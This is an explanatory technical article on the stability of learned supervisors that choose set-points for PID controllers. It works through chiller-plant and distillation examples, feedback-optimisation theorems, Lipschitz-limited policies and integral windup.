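# Safety of learned supervisors that set targets for subordinate controllers

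## What is a learned supervisor, and what does it control?

A learned supervisor is software that chooses targets for other controllers, using a method that comes from data or training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Factories, large buildings and vehicles already contain many small automatic controllers, each of which holds one measured quantity, such as a temperature or a speed, at a given value called its set-point. Operators or fixed rules have traditionally supplied the set-points. A learned supervisor chooses them instead, while the controllers below it stay the same and still operate the valves and motors.

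*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes software that DeepMind and Google, in partnership with the building-management firm Trane, used to run the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. A chiller plant cools water and pumps it to coils that cool the air. Every five minutes, the software read the plant's sensors and sent back twelve settings, including a target temperature between 40 and 52°F for the water leaving each chiller. The chiller's own controller then adjusted the machinery to hold that temperature.

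### The inner loop

In a simplified chiller with one valve, opening the valve wider makes the water colder. If the supervisor chooses a set-point of 44°F and the sensor reads 46°F, the controller subtracts the measurement from the set-point, gets an error of −2°F and opens the valve a little. It then measures again and repeats, perhaps every second. This process is called feedback. The controller doesn't need to forecast the warm afternoon or crowded lobby that heated the water, because it responds to the measured temperature. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as the active use of inputs to counteract disturbances so that outputs stay close to their set-points.

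Most such controllers use some version of the proportional-integral (PI) rule:

u(t) = K × [ e(t) + ( e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t) ) / T ]

In this formula, u is the change in valve position, e is the error at each time step, K is the controller's gain and T is its integral time, counted in steps. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula with a third, derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing, which makes the controller a PID controller. If K is −5 percentage points of valve opening per °F (negative because opening the valve lowers the temperature) and T is 10, an error of −2°F opens the valve by 10 points at once and by one more point for every step that the error lasts.

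The second term is needed because the first leaves some error uncorrected. The process gain is how far the temperature finally shifts for each point the valve moves, and it has a size and a sign. Let it be −0.2°F per point. With the proportional term alone, the water would settle at 45°F, because it takes a remaining error of one degree to keep the valve five points further open. In the 1920s plant operators corrected that offset by hand. Skogestad dates the first standard controller with "automatic reset", which is the integral term, to about 1934–35. With this term, the valve keeps moving until the error is zero, and then the running sum alone holds it in its new position.

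All of this assumes that the loop is stable, meaning that the temperature settles after a disturbance instead of swinging ever more widely. Engineers choose K to suit a particular process gain. If the real gain is several times larger, each correction overshoots, and with some delay in the pipes the swings can grow. If the gain has the opposite sign, every correction makes the error worse. The valve must also have room to move. Once it is fully open (saturation), commands to open it further have no effect, but the running sum keeps growing. This is called integral windup, and it slows the later recovery.

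The controller and the equipment it controls form an inner loop, which the supervisor can treat as a single object that takes in a set-point and delivers a temperature. If the loop responds roughly exponentially, it completes a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of any change after time t, where τ is the closed-loop time constant. Skogestad gives this fraction as 63% after one time constant, 95% after three, and 98% after four. With a τ of one minute, the water would be almost at its new target when the supervisor next acted, five minutes later. If the supervisor raises the set-point by a degree, the water ends up a degree warmer, whatever the valve's gain.

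### Layers of control

Industry stacked controllers in this way long before machine learning was used at the top. Skogestad describes an optimisation layer, a supervisory layer and a regulatory layer, each passing set-points to the one below. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* divides the layers slightly differently, counting sensors and valves as a separate tier. When analysing safety, it helps to list the protective devices separately too.

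| Layer | What it does | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Economic optimisation | Picks the cheapest or most profitable operating point | Minutes to hours |
| Supervision | Coordinates several variables and sets targets for single loops | Minutes |
| Regulation | Holds each variable at its set-point | Seconds |
| Protection | Blocks a command or stops equipment at a hard limit | At once, when the limit is reached |

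The speed of each control layer varies from plant to plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a regulatory layer that acts within seconds. *Combination of Site-Wide and Real-Time Optimization* (2024), which covers electrolysers, gives a timescale of minutes to hours for real-time optimisation and days or weeks for the scheduling layer above it. In the cooling trials, the closest equivalent to a protection layer was a set of safety checks in the building management system, which could change a command before it reached the equipment.

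In theory, mathematical optimisers run the upper layers, but according to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*, plants rarely use real-time optimisation and manual control is still common. Model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans its next moves with a model of the plant, is well established in refining and petrochemicals but has spread less than its promoters expected around 1990. So a learned supervisor will often replace a person or a set of rules. In the chiller plants, it took the place of a rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, which kept a fixed target for the condenser water (the water that carries heat out to the cooling towers).

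Stacking controllers works only if the upper layer is slow enough relative to the lower one. Engineers call this time-scale separation and measure it as the upper layer's time constant divided by the lower layer's. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a ratio of at least 4 and preferably 10; at about 3 or less, the two layers start to interact and resonate. The ratio compares how quickly each layer responds, which is not the same as how often the supervisor updates. It can also change during operation. A fall in the process gain slows the inner loop, which reduces the separation even if the supervisor is unchanged.

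### How a supervisor arrives at a set-point

The supervisor's choice of set-points is limited by action constraints and outcome constraints, and the difference between them matters more for safety than the choice of algorithm. An action constraint applies to the set-point itself. Luo and colleagues give the example a₁ ≤ 42, where a₁ is the temperature target of one chiller. Software can guarantee this constraint because it can check the set-point before sending it. An outcome constraint applies to what the plant does afterwards, such as keeping a sensor's highest reading over the coming period at or below 45. A person or model can only predict this in advance, and weather and occupancy may make the prediction wrong. The cooling software worked under 59 action constraints and 24 outcome constraints, which the paper calls observation constraints, and its designers promised only that it would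 always satisfy the action constraints.

The most direct design is a reinforcement-learning policy, a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs set-points. Training adjusts the network by trial and error to increase a long-run reward, such as energy saved. Because the trials can do damage, researchers in chemical process control usually run them on a simulator, and Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues point out that the policy is then only as good as the simulator. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes one arrangement in which a learned policy sets economic schedules and an MPC layer beneath it carries them out within the constraints.

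The cooling software chose its actions by search instead of using a policy network. Ten neural networks, trained on plant data, predicted energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes for any proposed set of actions. At each step, the program generated up to about 100,000 candidates that met the action constraints. It rejected those whose predicted readings, plus a margin for disagreement among the ten networks, broke an outcome constraint. From the rest, it normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for disagreement. About one time in twenty, it tried a promising but less certain candidate to learn from it. Luo and colleagues preferred search partly because they found it hard to build a policy network whose outputs would satisfy so many interlocking constraints.

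They call the result reinforcement learning, but the label is loose. Their core algorithm resembles the one that Gamble and Gao (2018) describe for Google's data centres in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the commercial buildings as a case of reinforcement learning but won't count the data centres without a public primary source, because the system there may have been predictive control. For safety, the mechanism matters more than the name, because a search can reject a candidate based on its predicted consequences, while a policy network alone has no such step unless someone adds it.

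Bayesian optimisation suits slower problems. It uses a small number of trials to fit a statistical model of how the objective depends on the set-points, then uses the model's uncertainty to pick the next trial. *VABO* (2021) applies it to a vapour-compression cooler to minimise steady-state power. Its three "set-points" are an expansion-valve position and two fan speeds, so they command actuators directly, while a separate feedback loop holds the room temperature. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues suggest that Bayesian optimisation is enough when the plant settles much faster than prices and demand change, because each choice of set-point is then independent of the others. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which handles sequences of decisions, becomes necessary when the plant settles about as slowly as prices and demand change, because each choice then affects later options.

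The newest kind is the language-model agent. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, connects an openly available language model to a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture into a light and a heavy product. Every five minutes, the model receives a written summary of the column's state and returns two purity targets with a short rationale. Fixed rules check the format and physical bounds, and a limiter caps how fast the targets can change. Conventional controllers then adjust the actuators to meet the targets, so the language model never controls an actuator directly. The model may not have been trained on the column, and its choices draw on its general training and the prompt.

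Other learned systems act below the level of set-points. Some tune the controller. In the design of Bloor and colleagues, a network continually resets the gains K and T of a PID controller, and *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses language models to propose the gains. Others drive the actuators directly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, describes both roles. It cites a simulated reactor on which an ordinary PID controller missed its target while learned agents tracked it closely. Such systems are also attractive because a supervisor that only moves set-points cannot fix a badly tuned loop. However, that supervisor can leave a well-tuned loop as it is, whereas a system that changes the gains alters the loop whose stability the engineers checked.

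Few real supervisors set only targets. In the cooling case, seven of the twelve settings were targets for temperature, flow or pressure, and the other five specified how many chillers, towers or pumps to run.

### Why engineers arrange it this way

The most obvious attraction of a learned supervisor is that everything already in the plant stays. Trane's system could switch between its own rules and the outside recommendations, but an operator had to enable the switch, and control returned to the rules if the software found no permissible action. In the data centres Gamble and Gao describe, the local control system similarly checked every instruction against its own limits, and staff could leave AI control at any time. An owner who would never let a neural network run a compressor directly may well let one suggest a target of 46°F instead of 44°F. Drawing on tests on a simulated industrial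 process, Gu (2026) argues more generally in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is better to augment trusted controllers than to replace them, because learned policies can find good operating points that simple controllers miss, but the finished policies are often unstable.

The supervisor also needs little data. Because the inner loops handle changes over seconds, it only has to learn what happens over minutes, and it needs no physics model of each building. One reading every five minutes comes to roughly 300 a day, and Luo and colleagues retrained every day on a data set that grew by about 10,000 examples a month. That is very little by the standards of machine learning, though it somewhat understates the difficulty of getting useful data. The plant's historical records were much larger but nearly useless for some purposes, because the old rules had repeatedly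 made the same choices, and early models trained on those records made predictions that didn't depend on the set-points. The useful data came from letting the software experiment on the working plant.

Setting targets infrequently also gives a supervisor more time to compute them. The cooling software had about a minute to score its candidates, and Rosenthal chose the supervisory layer for a language model partly because five to fifteen minutes is long enough for the model to respond.

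These practical reasons rest on an assumption that a poor supervisor should waste some energy but do nothing worse, because engineers designed and tested every inner loop and the supervisor may only request values in a range they approved. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) makes a similar assumption about a system that adjusts operating recipes as well as PID gains. It states that experts designed both, so they "should therefore be operationally safe within a certain expert-certified parameter space". Control theory offers some support for this idea. Skogestad argues that layers with different models and objectives need not conflict, since the lower layer follows the targets it receives.

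But Skogestad's argument holds only at steady state, with integral action in the controllers and enough time-scale separation. According to the same article, a conventional supervisory layer also looks after the regulatory layer so that valves and other inputs do not saturate. Software trained to cut an energy bill may replace the conventional supervisor without doing this. It also reads sensors that its own set-points affect, which creates a second feedback loop around the first, and the inner loop was not tuned to account for it. The approved range limits the supervisor's actions, but people are usually worried about outcomes. Rosenthal warns that a pair of set-points for the distillation column can look reasonable and "still be plant-unsafe a few cycles later".

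## How can choosing targets make a stable loop unstable?

Engineers usually test an inner loop by fixing the set-point, disturbing the plant and checking that the measured variable returns to the set-point. The loop can pass this test at every set-point in the approved range and still become unstable under a supervisor, because the test doesn't cover set-points that change in response to the plant.

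A supervisor that sets targets from plant readings creates a second feedback loop around the inner one. Each reading changes the target, the inner loop moves the plant towards it, and that movement changes the next reading. A timetable that lowers the chilled-water target at six every morning creates no such loop, because it sends the same targets whatever the sensors read. The outer loop has its own gain and delay, so it can oscillate even when the inner loop is stable. If the targets swing up and down every half hour, a good inner controller follows them closely, so its error stays small and doesn't reveal the problem.

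### A supervisor that keeps correcting

Suppose a supervisor has to bring the air leaving a cooling coil to 55°F but can choose only the target for the chilled water. Each extra degree in the water eventually warms the air by one degree. A change in the target reaches the air through two lags in a row. The water approaches its target with a time constant T, and the coil then follows the water with the same time constant. For the supervisor, the chiller and coil together are the inner loop. At any fixed target, the air settles without overshooting.

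The supervisor lowers the target while the air is too warm and raises it while the air is too cold, at a rate proportional to the remaining error:

dr/dt = k × (55 − y)

Here r is the water target, y is the air temperature and k is the supervisor's rate. When k is 0.1 per minute, an error of 1°F moves the target by 0.1°F each minute. The supervisor is therefore applying integral action one level above the subordinate controller.

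To see when the outer loop settles, imagine the air temperature swinging with a period of 2πT, which is about 31 minutes if T is five minutes. At that frequency, each lag delays the swing by an eighth of a cycle and shrinks it to 71% of its size, so the two lags together delay it by a quarter of a cycle and halve it. The supervisor adds another quarter of a cycle, because the target keeps falling until the air is no longer too warm. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late, and cools the air when the air is already too cold. Whether the swing grows now depends only on its size. The supervisor multiplies it by kT and the lags halve it, so it dies away only if kT/2 is less than one:

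k < 2/T

When T is five minutes, the limit is 0.4 per minute. The Routh test, a standard algebraic check for stability, gives the same limit when applied to the loop's characteristic equation, T²s³ + 2Ts² + s + k = 0.

At k = 0.6 per minute, each swing lasts about 27 minutes and is about 60% larger than the one before. A half-degree disturbance grows to five degrees in a little over two hours, unless a clamp on the target stops the growth and leaves a steady swing. When k is just below the stability limit, the swings fade slowly. The overshoot disappears only when k is below 4/(27T), or about 0.03 per minute. The supervisor's time constant, 1/k, is then 34 minutes, which is 3.4 times the ten-minute total of the two lags. This ratio is close to the minimum of 4 in Skogestad's rule of thumb for time-scale separation.

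The limit also changes with the plant. If T doubles to ten minutes, the limit halves to 0.2 per minute, and a supervisor that ran safely at 0.3 becomes unstable.

### A fixed policy

Many learned policies instead convert the current readings directly into a target, without accumulating anything. The key quantity is then the policy slope L, which is how much the target changes per unit change in the reading.

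Take an inner loop with a single lag T and a gain of one, and let y be the deviation of the measured variable from its usual value. Every h minutes, the policy reads y and sets the target L × y on the opposite side. Before the next update, the loop covers a fraction 1 − a of the distance to the target, where a = e^(−h/T). The next deviation is therefore

y(next) = [ a − (1 − a)L ] × y

The deviations shrink only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which for an opposing policy means

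L < (1 + a)/(1 − a)

| Time between updates | Largest stable slope | Factor per update when L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 T | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| T | 2.16 | −0.58 |
| 2 T | 1.31 | −1.16 |
| 5 T | 1.01 | −1.48 |

With a slope of 1.5 and an update every T minutes, a deviation of one degree becomes −0.58, then 0.34, and dies out. If the same policy updates only every 5T minutes, the deviation grows from one degree to −1.5, then 2.2, then −3.3.

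The advice to "run the supervisor slowly" is ambiguous. For the integrating supervisor it means using a smaller k, which helps keep the loop stable. People may take it to mean waiting longer between updates when the supervisor is a fixed policy, but that makes the loop less stable. The policy responds to a given reading by the same amount however long it has waited, and a longer wait gives the inner loop time to carry out the whole overcorrection. Once the plant settles fully between updates, lag no longer matters, and the loop is stable only if the policy slope times the process gain is below one.

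A better way to slow a fixed policy is to move the target only a fraction ε of the way towards the policy's choice at each update. This scales each move, whereas a rate limit caps its size. If the plant settles between updates, the loop is stable when ε is below 2/(1 + L), which is 0.8 for a slope L of 1.5 and 0.2 for a slope of 9.

Designers have a reason to want steep slopes, because a fixed policy with slope L leaves 1/(1 + L) of a lasting disturbance uncorrected, as proportional control does. If the policy jumps straight to its chosen target after each long wait, L can't exceed about one for the loop to stay stable, so at least half the disturbance remains. With partial steps, L can be 9, which leaves only a tenth.

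All this assumes that the policy opposes the deviation. If the policy moves the target in the same direction as the reading, any slope above one makes the loop unstable at every update interval.

### The theory of feedback optimisation

Control theorists have studied this second loop as feedback optimisation, in which an optimisation algorithm uses live measurements instead of a model's predictions. The integrating supervisor above is a simple case. It performs gradient descent on a cost equal to half the squared error, repeatedly moving the target in the direction that lowers that cost.

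*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the plant's dynamics change where the optimiser ends up. The cost, (y² − 1)², has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1. The plant is stable and oscillates a little before settling at the value of its input. If it settled instantly, the optimiser would go from the chosen starting point to 1. With the real dynamics, the optimiser starts from the same point but converges to 1, converges to −1 or diverges, depending on its gain. Even a stable outer loop may therefore take the plant to a different operating point from the one a steady-state calculation predicts.

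Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, prove how low the gain must be. In the terms used here, u is the set-point, x is the state of the inner loop, and h(u) is the state in which the loop finally settles. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- At every constant set-point, the loop approaches h(u) at least as fast as some decaying exponential.
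- The steady-state map h is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the set-point shifts the final state by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This puts a ceiling on the process gain.
- The gradient that the optimiser computes is also Lipschitz in the measured state. Call its constant M (the paper writes L, which is the policy slope here).
- The set-points whose steady-state cost is below any given level form a closed and bounded set, so the optimiser can't lower the cost for ever by running off to infinity.

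The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path the system can take. Each half of the system has one when it runs alone. For the plant with a fixed set-point, exponential stability guarantees a function W that measures how far the plant is from settling and falls at a rate of at least γ times the square of that distance. For the half that chooses the set-point, the cost serves as the Lyapunov function, since it falls when the plant settles instantly.

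When the two halves run together, each disturbs the other. Moving the set-point moves the state at which the plant should settle, which can raise W, and a constant ζ limits by how much. Meanwhile the optimiser reads a plant that hasn't settled and so computes a slightly wrong gradient, with an error that M limits. Hauswirth and colleagues add the cost and W with suitable weights and show that the total still falls whenever the optimiser's gain ε satisfies

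ε < γ/(ζM)

The optimiser can be fast if the plant is fast (large γ), but it must be slow if the cost is steep (large M). The same condition can also be read as a small-gain result, in which the loop is stable if the plant's gain times the optimiser's gain is less than one.

The bound guarantees stability below it, but a loop can remain stable far above it. In two randomly generated examples with 20 plant states, Hauswirth and colleagues found that instability began at about 10 times the bound in one and 290 times in the other. At 200 times the bound, the second example still converged, but much more slowly than the ideal algorithm. Menta, Hauswirth and colleagues had earlier derived a version of the bound for linear plants in *Stability of Dynamic Feedback Optimization with Applications to Power Systems* (2018). For the cooling coil above, their formula gives 0.08 per minute, a fifth of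 the true limit.

They also tested the limit on a more realistic system, a simulation of a standard 118-node power grid in which the optimiser chose generation set-points and conventional governors carried them out. The computed limit was 1.069 × 10⁻⁶, and the loop became unstable above about five times that value. In a 300-second run, they disconnected a generating unit and later two lines without updating the optimiser's steady-state map, and the loop stayed stable. An owner who keeps within the limit will often run the supervisor more slowly than necessary, but the limit is easy to calculate and requires little knowledge of the plant.

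Some algorithms that work well on a computer fail in this setting, including subgradient methods, which handle costs with a sharp corner such as |x|. The slope of |x| is −1 on one side of zero and +1 on the other, however small x is, so the optimiser pushes at full strength until x reaches zero and then reverses. A lagging plant overshoots every time and never settles at zero. Because the slope jumps at zero, no finite M exists for the theorem.

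Accelerated gradient methods build up momentum and damp it less over time, which in theory speeds up convergence. The stability bound for momentum methods compares the squared gain with the damping, so any fixed plant eventually violates it as the damping fades. Hauswirth and colleagues show this happening with a one-state plant and a quadratic cost. Momentum with constant damping avoids this problem if the damping is large enough.

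The corner problem probably also affects supervisors that choose targets by search, like the cooling software of Luo and colleagues. When two distant candidates have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in one reading can make the supervisor switch from one to the other, so the target jumps.

### Stability without time-scale separation

Slow supervisors respond late to weather, prices and faults, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid the speed limit. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, give a condition under which the outer loop is stable at any optimiser gain α. Let V₁ measure how far the plant is from its state at the optimum, and V₂ how far the set-point is from its best value. They require that

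dV₁/dt ≤ −μ₁V₁ + θ₁V₂

dV₂/dt ≤ α( −μ₂V₂ + θ₂V₁ )

with θ₁θ₂ < μ₁μ₂. The μ terms are the pull of each part back to the optimum, and the θ terms are the push it gets from the other part. The gain multiplies both terms in the second line, so raising it can't change which is stronger. Where the 2019 proof adds two functions together, this one follows whichever of the two (after weighting) is larger at the moment and shows that it is shrinking.

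An engineer can always meet the condition by adding a large enough penalty on the set-point to the cost function, but this moves the optimum. The paper's linear example suggests that the shift can be large, although its figures appear inconsistent. Bianchi and Dörfler calculate that the condition just holds, with a cost-function curvature of 0.02 against a required 0.0198, while the 2019 theorem would allow only gains below 10.1. With the matrices as printed, however, the plant's steady-state gain is 10/101, which raises the requirement to 0.198, and the loop is unstable by a Routh test for gains between about 112 and 2,260. They report that high gains converged in simulation, with some oscillation, so the plant they simulated may differ from the printed one. The instability doesn't contradict their theorem, because the printed plant doesn't meet its condition. Meeting it would take a penalty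 ten times as large, and the optimiser would then leave about 91% of a lasting disturbance uncorrected instead of about half.

Yousefi and Simpson-Porco (2025), in *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators*, change the optimiser's input and leave its cost function as it is. They attribute the instability to giving the optimiser a measurement taken while the plant is still moving, when it needs the value at which the plant will settle. They add an estimator, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts both the present output and the final output at the current set-point. The controller subtracts the difference between these predictions (present minus final) from the real measurement and passes the result to the optimiser.

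If the model is exact, this breaks the harmful loop because the plant's unsettled motion no longer reaches the optimiser. The estimator's error affects the optimiser, and the optimiser affects the plant, but neither effect feeds back. The system is then stable however fast the optimiser runs, as long as a separate step-size parameter stays below a limit that depends only on the cost function and the steady-state gain.

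A simulation tested frequency control on a power grid after a sudden 40 MW increase in load. The ordinary method oscillated continually when tuned to be fast and let the frequency dip further when tuned to be slow. With the estimator, the fast tuning was stable, even when the model left out the quick dynamics of the inverters (the electronics that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid).

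The guarantee covers linear plants with a constant disturbance, and it requires a model of how the plant moves as well as where it settles. That requirement is hard to meet in a building where engineers chose a learned supervisor because they had no such model. *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (2025) presents a third approach, which also removes the separation requirement, but only for costs with a suitable structure.

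### What carries over to learned policies

The part of the theory about the plant applies unchanged to a learned supervisor. How fast an inner loop settles and how far it finally moves don't depend on what chooses its targets, and engineers can estimate both from step tests. The part about the supervisor mostly doesn't apply, because the theorems cover algorithms that descend a known cost function. A trained network need not descend any function, and usually nobody knows how steeply its output changes with its input.

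The slope also varies with the state of the plant. A policy might change its target by 0.3 degrees per degree on ordinary days and by three degrees per degree near the edge of its training data, so tests on ordinary days would miss the dangerous region. Engineers can nudge each input in the logged data and measure how far the output moves, but this gives only a lower bound on the maximum slope. Retraining also changes the slope. The software of Luo and colleagues retrained daily, so a slope measured one day might not hold the next.

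One response is to limit the slope when building the network. Each layer can amplify a change in its input by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. *TACO* (2025), which trains a policy for acrobatic flight, checks this value after every training update and scales the layer down if it exceeds a cap k. These limits multiply across layers, so the overall slope of a network with n layers is at most kⁿ times the scaling of the inputs and outputs. With four layers, a cap of 2 allows a slope of up to 16 before scaling, and a cap of 1 allows a slope of up to 1. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each matrix by its largest singular value, which has a similar effect.

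These are guaranteed upper limits, although the true slope may be far lower. A softer method penalizes steep slopes during training, which discourages them without ruling them out. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used such constraints mainly to reduce oscillating movements. Smoother motion is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that a slow supervisor setting targets for a chiller will keep the loop stable. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that clamping a network's output to an approved range doesn't increase its slope bound.

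If the plant settles between updates, the loop is stable whenever the policy's slope times the process gain is below one in magnitude, whichever direction the policy pushes. But as in the fixed-policy example, this limit also leaves at least half of any lasting disturbance uncorrected. To allow steeper policies, the designer must also restrict their direction.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, do this for networks that choose set-points for reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that can raise or lower voltage without delivering net energy. They build the networks so that, taken together, the responses always oppose a change in voltage, a property called monotonicity. At each step, the set-point moves a fraction ε of the way towards the network's choice. They prove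 that the grid has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point if

ε < min{ 1, 2/(1 + L²X²) }

where L is the steepest slope of the combined policy and X is the largest response of the voltages to reactive power, which is the process gain. If L × X is 3, the step must be below 0.2. If it is 10, the step must be below about 0.02. For a single variable, the exact limit from the partial-step calculation above is 2/(1 + 3), or 0.5, in the first case, so the theorem is cautious by a factor of 2.5. Both calculations show that a steep policy can be safe if it opposes the deviation and takes small enough steps.

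The proof assumes that the grid is linear and settles instantly after each step. For the real, nonlinear grid, it guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points, and Yuan and colleagues don't specify how near. They tested the networks in simulation, using a model of a university microgrid and data from the campus.

Another line of work restricts the policy to stable operators, meaning networks whose output dies away when their input does, whatever weights training produces. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) shows how to build controllers from these networks so that the whole loop is stable by design. The method suits supervisors in that it starts from a stable plant, which existing controllers provide. It also needs a model of the plant, because the network receives the estimated disturbance instead of the raw measurement.

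Retraining remains a problem even then. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, point out that replacing one stabilising policy with another can destabilise the loop, although each would be safe if left in place. Every swap starts a new transient from wherever the plant happens to be, and a long series of swaps can keep adding energy. Their rule permits a swap only when the plant is close enough to rest:

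distance from rest ≤ r / [ G × (g + 1) ]

Here G is the gain of the plant with its existing controllers, g is the gain of the new policy, and r is a budget that the designer sets for that update. With G = 2 and r = 1, a new policy with a gain of 4 may take over only within 0.1 units of rest, while one with a gain of 1 may take over within 0.25. If the plant is farther from rest, the old policy stays in use. The new policy doesn't have to be optimal, so training can stop early without affecting the guarantee. But the guarantee requires a known upper limit on g, and no one has one for a language model that picks targets from a written summary.

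## What happens when a target cannot be reached?

The stability calculations above assume that an inner loop can reach any target the supervisor sends, but the reachable range changes with the weather and the load. A chiller that can cool its water to 42°F on a mild morning may reach only 46°F on a hot afternoon with the building full. The approved range usually doesn't change with these conditions, so a supervisor limited to 40 to 52°F could still send a target of 42°F that afternoon, and the chiller would miss it.

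*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes a control loop whose actuator stays saturated, or stuck at its limit, as operating in open loop, meaning without feedback. For example, if a water-cooling system is already at full output and the afternoon gets hotter, the water warms and the controller can't respond. Stability limits derived from linear analysis also stop applying.

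### Integral windup

Suppose an actuator at 100% can hold a variable no higher than 80, and the supervisor sets a target of 90. The controller has a gain of 1 and an integral time of five minutes, so its integral term changes by a fifth of the error every minute. When the command first reaches 100%, 10 points come from the proportional term and 90 from the integral term. The error stays at 10, so the integral term gains two points a minute, or 60 points over the next half hour. The supervisor then cuts the target to 70.

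| Moment | Target | Proportional term | Integral term | Command | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command reaches the limit | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100% |
| 30 minutes later | 90 | 10 | 150 | 160 | 100% |
| Just after the cut | 70 | −10 | 150 | 140 | 100% |
| 20 minutes after the cut | 70 | −10 | 110 | 100 | 100%, about to close |

For 20 minutes, the variable is ten points above its target and the actuator stays fully open. The controller follows its formula correctly throughout.

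The same arithmetic gives the delay for other cases. If the target was s points out of reach for t minutes, the new target is c points below the present reading, and T is the integral time, the actuator stays at its limit for another

( s × t − T × (s + c) ) / c

minutes, or for no time at all if the result is negative. After three hours at 90, the delay would be 170 minutes. A gentle cut makes it longer, because a small error unwinds the integral term slowly. If the supervisor lowers the target to 78 instead of 70 after the original half hour, the actuator stays fully open for two hours. A limiter that lets targets move only a little at each update can therefore prolong the problem, since the target may stay above 80 for several updates while the integral term is still growing.

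Meanwhile, the supervisor detects no effect from its cut. If it cuts again, it is correcting a plant with a long hidden delay, which can easily start an oscillation. According to *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026), windup is a routine operating condition in robotics, where large set-point steps are common. Supervisors that choose targets by search can also make large steps.

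### The standard remedies

Conditional integration stops the integral term from accumulating while the command is outside the actuator's range. In the example, the term stays at 90, and the command falls to 80% as soon as the supervisor cuts the target to 70. *On the equivalence of proportional-integral and proportional-resonant controllers with anti-windup* (2016) uses such a rule and warns that switching the integration on and off abruptly may cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth). It suggests a gradual transition if that happens.

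Back-calculation, which the 2020 paper on PID design traces to Fertik and Ross in 1967, lets the integral term run but pulls it back in proportion to the excess command. *DiffLoop* (2021) writes the update as

I(next) = I + kᵢ × error + b × (applied command − computed command)

where kᵢ is the integral gain and b sets the strength of the pull. If b is 0.2 per minute in the example, the command levels off near 110% instead of climbing to 160%. The cut to 70 takes 20 points off the proportional term, so the command drops to 90% and the actuator starts closing at once. With b at 0.05, the actuator stays open for about five more minutes.

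Both methods require data on what the actuator actually did, or at least on its limits. *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends putting a copy of the actuator's limits into the controller to avoid an extra measurement. If the copy is wrong, windup can return, for example when a technician has blocked a valve at 80% but the limit in the software is still 100%.

Both methods work without help from the supervisor, but neither makes 90 reachable. The supervisor itself can also wind up if it accumulates error. In the cooling-coil example, the supervisor moves the water target by 0.03°F per minute for each degree of error in the air. Suppose that on a hot day the chiller can't get the water below 44°F, and the air stays 2°F too warm for three hours. The target drifts from 44°F to about 33°F. If the load then eases until full cooling makes the air 2°F too cold, the target takes another three hours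 to climb back to 44°F, and the chiller runs at full capacity the whole time. Even perfect windup protection in the inner controller wouldn't help, because that controller is correctly tracking a target that is still out of reach. A floor of 40°F on the target would shorten the recovery to 67 minutes, as long as the supervisor also stops accumulating error at the floor.

The third remedy is to send the supervisor a signal that the lower layer is saturated, and in which direction. The supervisor then has to act on the signal. An integrating supervisor can freeze its target or pull it back towards the value the plant reached. A search program can discard candidates that lie further in the blocked direction. A policy network needs the signal as an input and needs training examples in which the signal was on, because otherwise its response to the signal is untrained. A learned supervisor that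 replaces a conventional one also has to take over the job of keeping the actuators out of saturation.

### What the learner can infer

While the actuator in the first example is at its limit, targets of 82, 90 and 120 all produce a reading of 80. Records from such periods can't show which target is better, and a model fitted to them may predict that the target has no effect.

Because of windup, targets that look equivalent at first may have different consequences later. Half an hour with the target at 82 adds only 12 points to the integral term, and the actuator begins to close as soon as the supervisor cuts the target to 70. If the target was 90 instead, the actuator stays at full power for another 20 minutes after the cut. A model that predicts only 15 minutes ahead would score the two targets equally. Working anti-windup mostly removes the difference.

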